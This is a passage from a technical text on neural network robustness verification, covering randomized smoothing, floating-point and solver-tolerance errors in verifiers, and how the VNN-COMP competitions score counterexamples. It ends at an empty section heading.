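With σ = 0.5, a share of 90% gives R = 0.64 and a share of 99% gives R = 1.16. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone when all the other classes are grouped together. A particular g may be robust beyond R, so R is a lower bound on its radius.

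#### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They first run 100 noisy copies of the image through f and pick the most common class. Then they draw 100,000 new copies, count how often f returns that class, and compute a lower confidence bound on p, which they use in place of p in the formula. They draw new copies because the class may have come first in the small sample partly by luck.

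If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the estimate of p is 0.99 and the lower bound at α = 0.001 is about 0.989. Using the lower bound instead of the estimate reduces the radius from 2.33σ to 2.29σ. If the lower bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains and gives no radius. An abstention is like an unresolved query, since it comes with no counterexample and g may well be robust.

The confidence level 1 − α is the minimum probability that the sampling gives a correct lower bound on p. If the bound is correct, g returns the same class for every perturbation smaller than R, so 99.9% confidence does not mean that only 99.9% of perturbations are safe. With probability at most α, an unusually favourable sample makes the bound too high, and R may then be too large.

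That probability applies to each image separately. Over 10,000 images, α = 0.001 allows up to 10 false certificates on average, so Cohen and colleagues call their test-set results "approximate" certified accuracy. Someone who wants 99.9% confidence in all 10,000 certificates together can set α to one ten-millionth for each image, which reduces the certified radius only slightly.

#### The limit set by the number of samples

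The number of samples puts a ceiling on the radius. Suppose all n copies agree. If the true share were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ, so the lower confidence bound is the p for which pⁿ = α. The largest radius that the procedure can certify is then

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound on p is 0.99993 and R is about 3.81σ. Cohen and colleagues round this to 4σ, but reaching 4σ would take about 218,000 samples, and 5σ would take about 24 million. Reducing α to one ten-millionth lowers the maximum R for 100,000 samples only to about 3.60σ.

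A classifier that returned the same class for every input would have an infinite radius, but this procedure would certify a radius of only 3.81σ. With σ = 0.25, the sampling limits the certified radius to 0.95, so certified accuracy at a radius of 1 is zero for every network, however robust it is.

A larger σ raises the largest radius that can be certified, but f then has to classify noisier images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49%, with σ = 0.25 and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At radius 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%, with σ = 1 and an ordinary accuracy of 44%.

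Taking fewer samples also lowers certified accuracy below the ceiling. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimates that this drop, averaged over a range of radius thresholds, is at most about z/√n, where n is the number of samples and z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. That is about 1 percentage point for 100,000 samples and 10 points for 1,000. The sample size therefore affects the result much as a verifier's time limit does, and a paper should report it.

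Computing radii by sampling each image takes more than 1,500 GPU hours for 50,000 ImageNet images at 100,000 samples each, according to *RRISE* (2026). The paper's method trains a second network to predict the smoothed class probabilities and then calibrates the predicted radii on other data. The guarantee depends on that calibration, so these radii need a different label from radii computed by sampling.

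#### Using the smoothed classifier

The certificate applies to an ideal g, but a deployed system has to estimate g's output from samples for each prediction. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains when the two leading classes are too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An adversary can make abstentions more common. A perturbation slightly smaller than R may leave the correct class with a share just above one half. The ideal g still answers correctly, so the certificate holds, but the sampled version will often abstain. Users of the system have to decide whether an abstention counts as a failure.

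A certifier must also compute vote shares out of the same total that its proof uses. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) audits a released certifier whose code discards low-confidence predictions before counting votes. The certifier's radius formula uses probabilities among the remaining predictions, but its proof is about probabilities among all predictions.

For example, suppose f returns A with high confidence for 39% of all noisy copies and B for 1%, and the code discards the other 60%. A then has 97.5% of the remaining votes, which would give a radius of 1.96σ. But by the worst-case argument, with shares of 39% and 1%, B could overtake A at a distance of 1.02σ.

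### Other probabilistic guarantees

Some methods keep the original network and weaken the guarantee to a probabilistic one. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, which builds on linear bound propagation. Linear bound propagation needs a range for the input of every hidden unit, and PT-LiRPA estimates these ranges from random samples. The sampled ranges are narrower than the proved ones, so the final bounds are tighter. At a confidence of at least 99%, the certified ε was up to 3.62 times as large as with worst-case methods.

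Adversarial examples are rare, so random samples tend to miss them. A classical result by the statistician Samuel Wilks implies that with 459 random inputs, one can be 99% confident that at most 1% of the region gives a value below the smallest one observed. But every counterexample could lie in that 1%. Marzari and colleagues recognise that this result does not limit how far the true minimum may be below the observed one, and they use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, to bound that distance. They describe probabilistic and provable methods as "fundamentally different in nature" and offer their method for queries that ordinary verifiers cannot settle.

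Other guarantees allow some counterexamples. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024) separates inputs with no counterexample within ε from inputs where a random point within ε has less than a 10% chance of changing the prediction. Inputs in the second group pass a test against random noise but may fail against an attacker. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) estimates a network's overall robustness risk within a chosen error at a chosen confidence level. This estimate does not guarantee robustness for any particular input.

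| Guarantee | What it is about | Are counterexamples ruled out? | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier or Lipschitz certificate | the network | yes, within the radius | none from sampling |
| Randomized smoothing | the smoothed classifier | yes, within the radius | at most α per image |
| PT-LiRPA | the network | yes, if the sampled ranges are right | 1% or less, as stated |
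| Probabilistic local robustness | the network near one input | no, they may fill up to 10% of the region | depends on how the probability is computed |
| Estimated global risk | the network over a population | no | at most a chosen δ |

A column headed "certified radius" that mixes these rows would compare different claims about different classifiers. When Cohen and colleagues plotted their results against a deterministic method, they noted that one curve showed certified accuracy and the other approximate certified accuracy. A table can include the classifier, the confidence level and the number of samples to make the same distinction clear.

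A report of a safe radius should also name the distance used. Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives a Euclidean radius, whereas most of the verifier results above are for a limit on the change to each pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by ε moves the image a Euclidean distance of 28ε. If every pixel changes by the same amount, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 guarantees safety only up to a change of about 0.018 per pixel, even though 0.5 looks much larger than the per-pixel radius of 0.1 that a verifier might report.

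## What computer arithmetic does to a guarantee

Verification theory mostly treats a network as a function of real numbers. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round most results, so a guarantee involves three objects that may not agree:

- the ideal network, which calculates with real numbers and never rounds
- the verifier's own computation, which usually rounds
- the deployed network, which runs on particular hardware and software and rounds in its own way

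Most verifiers try to prove properties of the ideal network, meaning the network computed in real arithmetic. Rounding inside the verifier can make the proof wrong, and even a correct proof may not hold for the deployed network, which also rounds. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic for both the verifier and the deployed network. The list includes the winner of the last two competitions, so this assumption is normal in the field.

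### Rounding inside the verifier

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits. The common 32-bit format, float32, has 24, or about 7 decimal digits. Float64 has 53 (about 16 decimal digits) and float16 has 11 (about 3). After each operation, the computer normally rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. The relative error of one operation is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in float32 and 10⁻¹⁶ in float64, except when the result is extremely small or large.

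An upper bound is sound only if the stored number is at least as large as the true value, and rounding to the nearest number can raise or lower a result. If the exact result of a calculation is 0.40000001, float32 stores about 0.400000006, which is slightly too low. A verifier performs millions of such operations, and the errors can add up.

In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot checked tools for wrong answers on nine queries from SAT-ReLU, a competition benchmark with known answers. They switched off the attacks that many tools run first, so that each tool had to rely on its proof method, and allowed five minutes per query. On two queries that have counterexamples, α,β-CROWN on a CPU and PyRAT on a GPU both returned "unsat", which wrongly means "verified".

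Tsao and Talbot attribute these answers to rounding, but they did not isolate the cause, and an ordinary bug could produce the same answers. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN ran with its attacks switched on and made no mistakes on this benchmark. When an attack finds the counterexample first, an error in the proof method cannot affect the answer.

### Solver tolerances

General-purpose optimisers add another source of error, because they accept solutions that slightly break the constraints. By default, according to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, a linear constraint may be off by up to 10⁻⁶ and an integer variable by up to 10⁻⁵. These tolerances are separate from the gap tolerance, and they are absolute, so they allow the same error whether a variable ranges up to 1 or up to 1,000.

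This matters for the mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU, where the constraint y ≤ u·a is meant to force the output y to 0 when the unit is off (a = 0). Suppose the upper limit u is 1,000. The solver also accepts a = 0.00001 as a zero, and then

y ≤ 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01.

A unit that the solver treats as off can therefore still output 0.01. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* calls this leak a trickle flow. Similarly, if a unit is on and the lower limit is −1,000, the solver can accept an output 0.01 above the unit's input.

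Whether a leak of 0.01 matters depends on the margin. Papers rarely publish the margins they prove, and a verifier that stops as soon as its bound crosses zero may have proved only a tiny one. If the proved margin is 0.3, one such leak is harmless unless a large weight multiplies it, but a hundred could add up to 1. The leak is a hundred times larger than the output differences of up to 0.0001 that the 2026 competition treats as possible numerical noise when it checks counterexamples. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reports false claims of robustness from Tjeng and colleagues' verifier at margins of around 10⁻⁷, about 100,000 times smaller than the leak.

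The direction of the error matters as much as its size. Like a relaxation, a leak only adds behaviour that the real network does not have. On its own, it can loosen a bound or produce a false counterexample, but it does not cause a verifier to report a false property as verified.

Other tolerances can make a reported upper bound too low. A solver proves its upper bound using a second set of constraints, called the dual, and Gurobi also lets each of these be off by 10⁻⁶. If the variable corresponding to such a constraint can reach 1,000, the reported bound may be 0.001 too low. Many verifiers also use the solver to compute the ranges l and u of hidden units, and if a range is slightly too narrow, every later step leaves out some of the network's real behaviour.

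A solver can return a completely wrong answer when a problem is badly scaled. Gurobi describes a test problem with an optimal value of about −4,497. Rescaling its variables by factors of up to 10⁸ should not change that value, but the solver then reported "infeasible or unbounded". Every variable in a verification query has finite limits, so a programmer might reasonably take this message to mean "infeasible" and record a false "verified". The example is extreme because its coefficients span about 27 orders of magnitude, while Gurobi recommends no more than six.

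Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁹ would cut the leak in the example from 0.01 to 0.000001. According to Gurobi's *IntFeasTol*, that is the smallest whole-number tolerance allowed, and very tight settings can greatly increase the running time. Reducing u is often better, because tighter ranges make the search both faster and more accurate. With u = 10 and the default tolerance, the leak is at most 0.0001.

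### The deployed network adds in its own order

With real numbers, the order of addition makes no difference. In floating point it does. Float64 can store every whole number up to 2⁵³, but not 2⁵³ + 1, which it rounds back to 2⁵³. Working from left to right,

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

Every unit in a network adds up weighted values, often thousands of them, and the network file does not usually specify the order of addition. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the usual format for networks given to verifiers, does not specify it. A GPU splits a sum among many processors and may combine the partial sums differently from one run to the next. Software may also choose a different algorithm for the same layer depending on the workload, or merge two layers into one to save time.

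Jia and Rinard compared five ways of computing a convolutional layer in PyTorch. The five usually gave slightly different results after a single layer. One of the five, the Winograd algorithm, is faster but has larger rounding errors. It also uses a different formula, so a bound that allows only for changes in the order of addition would not cover it.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "sound". A verifier has theoretical soundness if its bounds contain the output of the ideal network, even though the verifier itself calculates in floating point. It has practical soundness if its bounds contain the output that the deployed network produces, including any variation from run to run. Theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

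A theoretically sound verifier can compute an interval that excludes the deployed network's output. Suppose a verifier uses interval arithmetic and always rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. It calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 without rounding and gets [1, 1], which contains the true answer. But a deployed network that calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double precision outputs 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³.

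If the verifier performs operations in the same order as the deployed network, its interval contains the network's output. For example, it rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³ for the lower bound and up to 2⁵³ + 2 for the upper bound. Subtracting 2⁵³ then gives [0, 2], which contains both the exact answer of 1 and the deployed network's answer of 0.

In general, outward-rounded interval arithmetic bounds the deployed result if the verifier performs the same operations in the same order and its number format is no more precise than the deployed one. The deployed format can then represent the interval's endpoints exactly, so rounding to the nearest number cannot move the deployed result past them. A more precise verifier can produce bounds that exclude the deployed result. With 2²⁴ in place of 2⁵³, a float64 verifier gets exactly 1 in either order, while a float32 network can output 0.

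These conditions are hard to meet when the order of operations is unknown or changes between runs, because the verifier then has to cover every possible order. Szász and colleagues argue that this takes far more computation, and that none of the leading verifiers they know of guarantees the network's result in deployment.

For ordinary networks, the errors appear to be small. Murray looked for float32 counterexamples to a formally verified Lipschitz certifier that uses exact arithmetic. A search for the smallest distances found counterexamples on three normally trained image classifiers, at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. An attack on the certified test images at the usual distances, from 0.141 to 0.3, found none. The attack could have missed some, but the result suggests that most certified images have enough margin to absorb the rounding. The errors are larger in float16,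 where the same search for the smallest distances found counterexamples between 0.0004 and 0.009.

Verifiers that find the exact worst case are more exposed to rounding error than Lipschitz certifiers, because they can prove robustness however small the margin is. Researchers have also designed networks to make verifiers give false guarantees, so the reassuring results for ordinary networks don't apply to a network from an untrusted source.

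### Removing rounding error from the verifier

Outward rounding accounts for the verifier's own errors by making every bound slightly looser. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) uses it in GPUPoly, a GPU verifier based on linear bounds. GPUPoly replaces each coefficient in its bounds with an interval. It also widens the terms of every sum, aiming to cover any order of addition in the deployed network. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations, and it means GPUPoly can't use the standard, highly optimised matrix arithmetic libraries.

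Support for outward rounding varies between tools. PyRAT rounds outward on a CPU but not on a GPU, because programs cannot control the rounding direction in PyTorch. In the test by Tsao and Talbot, the CPU version settled only one of the nine queries, which they attribute to the time spent switching the processor between rounding directions. Their own solver, JET, rounds outward on both kinds of processor. It gave no wrong answers but timed out on seven of the nine queries.

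Exact rational arithmetic avoids rounding by storing every number as a fraction, but the fractions can grow very long, which makes the calculations slow. The formally proved certifier that Murray tested works this way, and for a CIFAR-10 network it takes tens of hours to bound how much the layers can stretch their inputs. Murray's version does the heaviest part of the calculation in float64, tracks the largest possible rounding error and adds it to the result. It takes 19.5 seconds, and its bounds agree with the original certifier's to within about 4 parts in 10¹¹.

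Exact versions of mixed-integer solvers also exist. In 2020 Jia and Rinard described them as limited in performance and not yet applied to neural networks.

None of this changes how the deployed network rounds. The counterexamples in Murray's study were to a certifier that made no rounding errors.

### Adding explicit error terms

To cover the deployed network, Murray calculates how far its outputs can be from those of the ideal network and subtracts this from the margin. In place of the ordinary Lipschitz check, M > L·ε, the new check is

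M − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where M is now the margin that the deployed network computes for the original image. E₁ is the largest possible rounding error in that margin, and E₂ is the largest possible rounding error at any other input within distance ε. Both terms are necessary because the Lipschitz constant describes only the ideal network. The argument has to pass from the deployed network to the ideal one at the original image, and back again at the perturbed image.

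The error terms come from a standard result about sums of products. If a unit adds n products in any order and each operation has a relative error of at most r, the total rounding error is at most (1 + r)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a tiny allowance for numbers close to zero. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, this factor is about 0.02% in float32 and about 350% in float16, which makes the float16 bound useless. Murray carries these errors forward layer by layer and also checks that no number grows too large for the format.

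The loss in verified accuracy is usually small in float32. "Worst-case terms" use only the weights and the size of the input. "Measured terms" also use a float64 run of the network on the same image, which gives tighter limits. The last two columns are for GPUPoly.

| Verified accuracy | Ideal network | Worst-case terms | Measured terms | GPUPoly, ideal | GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
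| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

(Fashion MNIST contains images of clothing, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.)

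The two tools check different regions. GPUPoly limits the change to each pixel, and Murray chose the limit so that its region fits inside the Euclidean one. It is fairer to compare how many certificates each tool loses when it has to allow for float32 rounding. GPUPoly loses most of its certificates on three of the five networks, even though Murray's modified version of it undercounts the rounding. In its original float32 mode, GPUPoly verified 90.46% on MNIST and at most 0.02% on each of the others. It allows for an error in every product, and these allowances build up through the layers, whereas Murray's method makes one deduction at the end.

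CIFAR-10 is the exception for Murray's method. Rounding error grows with the size of the input, while the ordinary allowance L·ε depends only on the perturbation. In Euclidean norm, a typical CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as large as the perturbation, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Network size does not explain the exception, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers but loses less than one percentage point.

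In float64, neither tool lost any certificates after allowing for rounding. Running the deployed network in float64 would therefore solve most of the problem, but it would be slower and use more memory, which few users of large networks would accept.

Murray's result partly addresses practical soundness, since it holds for any order of addition. It still requires the hardware to round each operation in the standard way, and it does not cover merged layers or special-purpose hardware routines. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the certifier is a separate Python program without such a proof.

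### Verifying or changing what runs

Another approach is to verify the program code of the deployed network, including its floating-point operations. The benchmark in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* shows that this is still hard. ESBMC, a general-purpose program verifier, answered 162 of 912 queries, all correctly, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. Another, CBMC, answered 371 correctly but reported 121 violations that did not exist. Giving CBMC a standard library's source code for the mathematical functions that the networks call reduced the false violations to 25. A third tool, PeSCo, wrongly reported between 10 and 27 properties as true, depending on the library. A tool that models floating point in detail can still be unsound if it models something else incorrectly.

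Developers can also change the network to make it easier to reason about. A quantized network replaces floating-point numbers with small integers, usually of 8 bits. Adding integers is exact as long as no total exceeds the available range, so the order of the additions no longer matters. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, describes the network's integer arithmetic bit for bit in a mixed-integer program, so the proof is about the arithmetic that the device performs.

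Quantization changes the network, so it can lower accuracy, and a proof for the quantized version may not hold for the original. Many quantized networks still use floating point to rescale numbers between layers, which brings back some of the rounding. If the verifier relies on an ordinary mixed-integer solver, the solver's tolerances still apply. Cordeiro and colleagues mention that integer networks can instead be verified with solvers that work directly on the bits.

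A third option is to make the deployed software add in a fixed order. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check other people's neural network computations within a tolerance, notes that such software exists but is much slower and takes a lot of engineering work. It also mentions a tool, FPRev, that can work out the order a given system uses, which a verifier could then follow.

### Requiring a safety margin

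The easiest remedy is to have the verifier prove that the correct class scores higher than every other class by at least τ, rather than by any positive margin. This takes only a small change to the query and works with any tool. However, the verifier can no longer certify images whose true margin is between 0 and τ, even though the ideal network is robust on them.

Choosing τ is difficult. A value such as 0.0001 is meaningful only relative to the scale of the outputs, since multiplying all the weights and biases in the last layer by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same but makes every margin 1,000 times larger. Setting τ comfortably above the differences seen in tests is sensible for an ordinary network, but it is not a guarantee. Jia and Rinard warn that adjusting parameters in this way cannot make a verifier sound. A guarantee requires proved limits on the rounding errors of both the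 verifier and the deployed network, and a τ larger than their sum.

### What "exact" can mean

The small network h has a maximum of 0.5, and a computer would get the same value. Rounding can change the output of a trained network, but it never changes the output of h, because h's weights are simple enough that every intermediate result either fits the number format or is negative and becomes zero.

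For a trained network, "the exact maximum is 0.5" can mean that the ideal network's maximum lies in a narrow interval around 0.5, with both ends rounded outward. This claim is precise, but it doesn't determine what the deployed network will output. The
statement can also mean that 0.5 is the largest output of one fixed implementation. An implementation that always adds in the same order has a definite largest output because a computer can represent only finitely many inputs, but that output may differ on another GPU. Papers usually use "exact" in a weaker sense than either of these, to mean that a solver closed the gap to within its tolerance, though nobody bounded the remaining numerical error.

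An exact error rate is less sensitive to numerical error than an exact maximum, because it comes from counting yes-or-no answers. Tjeng and colleagues' figure of 4.38% means 438 of 10,000 images. A numerical error changes that figure only if it reverses the answer for some image, which can happen only when the image's worst-case margin is close to zero. If three images had such margins and the other 9,997 answers were certain, the error rate would be known to within 0.03 percentage points.

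Those few images may have no single right answer, because the same image can be robust on one computer and not on another. The 2026 competition makes its decisions repeatable by fixing the software version, the processor type and the tolerance with which it checks counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot settle borderline cases independently of the implementation.

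## Checking a result of violated

A result of "violated" comes with its own evidence, an input on which the property should fail. Anyone who has the network can check that evidence by replaying the counterexample:

1. Confirm that the input lies in the allowed region.
2. Run the network on it.
3. Confirm that the output breaks the property.

Suppose a tool returns x = 0.5 as a counterexample to the claim that the small network h stays below 0.4 for inputs between −1 and 1. The input is in that range, and h outputs 0.5, which violates the claim. Checking this takes one run of the network, however long the search took. The check doesn't depend on the verifier's relaxations, solver settings or possible bugs, so nobody has to trust the verifier.

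The check is unreliable only when the output is very close to the threshold. The input x = 0.4 also breaks the property, but h is exactly 0.4, so an error in the last digit could reverse the answer. In a trained network, the last digits depend on the hardware and the order of additions, so such an input can break the property on one machine and satisfy it on another.

Verifiers have some tendency to return such borderline inputs. An attack often stops at the first input that crosses the threshold, which may be barely past it. A solver that lets constraints be off by 10⁻⁶ can return an input that falls just short of the threshold. A tool can reduce the problem by continuing to search for a larger violation, such as by moving from x = 0.4 to x = 0.5. This doesn't help if the network's worst case is within rounding error of the threshold.

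### Replaying the right input on the right network

A counterexample saved as decimal text with too few digits may no longer violate the property. Reproducing a float32 number exactly can take nine significant digits, and a float64 number can take 17, so a file that keeps six may describe a slightly different input.

Rounding can also put a counterexample just outside the allowed region. If a pixel's upper limit is 0.3, the nearest float32 number is about 0.300000012, which is over the limit. A strict checker that reads the limit more precisely will reject it. The tool should use the next float32 number down, about 0.299999982.

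The replay should also run on the network that the claim is about. For a claim about a deployed system, it should run on the deployed software and hardware, which Szász and colleagues argue should be the target of verification. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* translates networks into C code with the tool onnx2c and likewise replays counterexamples on the C code, because the translation could add or remove violations.

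An ordinary floating-point run is not enough to check a claim about the ideal network, because it only approximates that network's output. Outward-rounded interval arithmetic is practical here, since there is only one input to evaluate. If every value in the resulting interval violates the property, the ideal network violates it too. For a ReLU network, exact fractions can decide the result even when there is a tie.

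### Why the 2025 competition scored its results twice

VNN-COMP replays counterexamples with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and ignores any outputs the tools report. While preparing the 2025 results, the organisers found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues write that they had not seen this in earlier competitions.

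They therefore published two sets of scores. With zero tolerance, a counterexample was valid only if the replay broke the property exactly as written. With a small tolerance, it was also valid if it missed by no more than 10⁻⁶. The number of errors in the main track rose for five of the seven tools.

| Tool | Errors, zero tolerance | Errors, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | Benchmark with the extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
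| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | sentence classification |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom (indoor images) |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | none |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | none |

The more lenient test produced more errors because it let more counterexamples from one tool count as evidence against another tool's "verified". Each tool's count of correct "verified" answers fell by exactly as much as its errors rose. CORA's, for example, fell from 926 to 908. No tool's count of "violated" answers changed, which implies that borderline counterexamples earned points under both scorings and that the tolerance only affected whether they counted against other tools' "verified" answers.

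With zero tolerance, contradictory answers could therefore both earn points. The CIFAR-100 benchmark has 200 queries. NNV received credit for verifying 190 of them and α,β-CROWN for finding violations in 29. These add up to 219, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 queries. With the tolerance, NNV lost credit for exactly 19 queries. Each one lowered its score by 160 points, the 10 it had earned plus a 150-point penalty, so its benchmark total fell from 1,900 to −1,140.

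This moved NNV from fifth place to sixth, behind nnenum. The ranking did not change otherwise, according to *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, a message to participants (Wu, 2025). The tolerance therefore affected competitors' places much less than it affected the error counts.

Most of the 433 extra errors were probably real. The 30 on SoundnessBench were certainly real if the benchmark is built correctly, because all of its properties that year were false by design. SobolBox, which is unsound by design, accounts for 382 of the 433. NNV's developers say the tool includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain its 19 extra errors.

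PyRAT's two disputed proofs are harder to judge. Its developers describe it as sound under floating-point arithmetic, and that year it ran on a machine without a GPU, where it can round outward. The proofs may have been correct, and the counterexamples against them may have been valid only because of the tolerance.

### The 2026 rule

A tolerance can cause a true property to be judged false. For example, the claim that h is always below 0.5000005 is true, since the maximum of h is 0.5, and a good verifier can prove it. But the output at x = 0.5 is only 5 × 10⁻⁷ below the threshold, so with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, x = 0.5 counts as a valid counterexample and the correct proof counts as an error.

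Ladner and colleagues say the rule changed in 2026 because applying a tolerance to the constraints changes the problem, so one tool can solve the original query while another solves the relaxed one. A tolerance on the input is especially risky because it enlarges the input region. If a network's output can change 1,000 times as fast as its input, moving 10⁻⁶ outside the region can change the output by 0.001.

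Under the new rule, the organisers check a counterexample as follows:

1. The input must satisfy the original input constraints, with no tolerance.
2. The organisers run the network on it in a fixed environment: ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12, on the processor (not the GPU) of the machine type that the tool's team chose.
3. They compare the output with the original output constraints, which describe a violation.

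| Input | Output | Class | Points | Can it refute a "verified"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inside the region | meets the constraints exactly | CORRECT | 10 | yes |
| inside the region | misses by at most 10⁻⁴ | CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE | 10 | no |
| inside the region | misses by more | incorrect | −150 | no |
| outside the region | any | incorrect | −150 | no |

The output tolerance is 100 times larger than in 2025, but it can no longer lower another tool's score. It allows a tool to get credit for a real violation when the reference software computes a slightly different output. In the example of h, the tool that returned x = 0.5 and the tool that proved the property would each earn 10 points.

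Contradictory answers can therefore both score points, and a wrong "verified" keeps its points if every counterexample against it is borderline. In 2025, the 30 wrong answers on SoundnessBench kept their points this way under zero tolerance. This drawback seems acceptable, since a 150-point penalty should rest on firm evidence. But it makes the absence of a penalty weaker support for a "verified" answer than it appears.

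Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the class of a borderline counterexample can still depend on the details of the reference run. Three of the 13 tools also ran on one machine type and ten on another, so the same borderline input could in principle get a different class depending on which tool submitted it.

#### What the 2026 counts show

The published results do not divide the "violated" answers into CORRECT and CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE, so readers cannot tell how many needed the tolerance. They give one total per tool, along with a count of answers that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. These are the figures for the main track:

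| Tool | Violated | Incorrect, or no counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 0 |
| n2v | 1,045 | 0 |
| Bright | 1,022 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 14 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 898 | 1 |
| ACT | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 955 |

The last column counts different faults together, so a total doesn't show which fault occurred. Agate, an early version of a new verifier, had 46 penalties on ACAS Xu, where 47 queries are violated, and 661 on the sentence-classification benchmark, where 662 are. These totals could mean that Agate detected violations but did not supply usable counterexamples, or that it wrongly reported false properties as verified, which is far more serious.

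The sentence-classification benchmark also accounts for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties and 54 of nnenum's 58. In 2025 neither tool had any penalties on that benchmark under either scoring. The stricter input check is one possible cause, but the queries changed between the two years, and the tools may have too.

### Genuine and merely formal counterexamples

If every replay confirms a counterexample, the property is false as written. Users might still not object to what the network did, because the property only approximates what people want. An early example was the ACAS Xu property that failed on 35 networks for an acceptable reason.

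Sometimes the counterexample could never occur as a real input. Verifiers usually let a pixel take any value in a range, but an 8-bit image has only 256 brightness levels. At ε = 2/255, each pixel of such an image has at most five possible values. Rounding the counterexample to those values may restore the correct prediction, and then that counterexample is no threat to a system that accepts only 8-bit images.

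In the competition's sentence-classification benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways and used the smallest box containing all the resulting lists as the region. A counterexample is a point in that box, and it need not correspond to any sentence. In 2026, 662 of the 1,080 queries were violated, but this does not mean that someone could write 662 sentences that fool the classifiers.

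In other cases the input is realistic and the network's answer is defensible. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues) shows a handwritten 0 that α,β-CROWN altered until the network classified it as a 6. The altered image does look like a 6, so a person might well accept either answer. In another example, the network classifies an altered 1 as a 3 although the image still looks like a 1, which a person would recognise as a mistake. Both images are valid counterexamples.

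To estimate how common the first kind is, Afzal and colleagues used a group of other classifiers in place of a human expert. They counted a label as acceptable for an image if about 30% of the group chose it, so an image could have several acceptable labels. They called a counterexample a false positive if the network's label for it was acceptable.

By this measure, 190 of 3,320 counterexamples on the digit networks (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 on the CIFAR-10 networks (3.4%) were false positives. The paper's headline figures of 6.9% and 1.95% cover only one network of each type, at one perturbation size.

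Afzal and colleagues then checked the counterexamples for those two networks by hand.

| | Digit network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the classifiers | 48 | 12 |
| Of these, false positives by hand as well | 35 | 8 |
| Further false positives found by hand | 44 | 27 |
| Total by hand | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper reports 12.86% for the digit network, but this figure does not match its own counts. The classifiers missed more than half of the false positives that people saw, so they are a poor substitute for an expert. The hand check also has a weakness, since it depends on the researchers' judgement of images that are ambiguous almost by definition.

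They also tried a property that lets the network give any label the group of classifiers considers acceptable for the original image, so an image that could be a 1 or a 7 may count as either. On the same digit network, the number of false positives found by hand fell from 79 to 22, but the number of violated images fell only from 695 to 682, and the other 13 were verified. For most images with a false positive, the verifier evidently found another counterexample nearby that a person would call a mistake. A counterexample whose label a person would accept is therefore weak evidence that the network is safe around that image, and it is better to correct the property and run the query again.

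## Checking a result of verified

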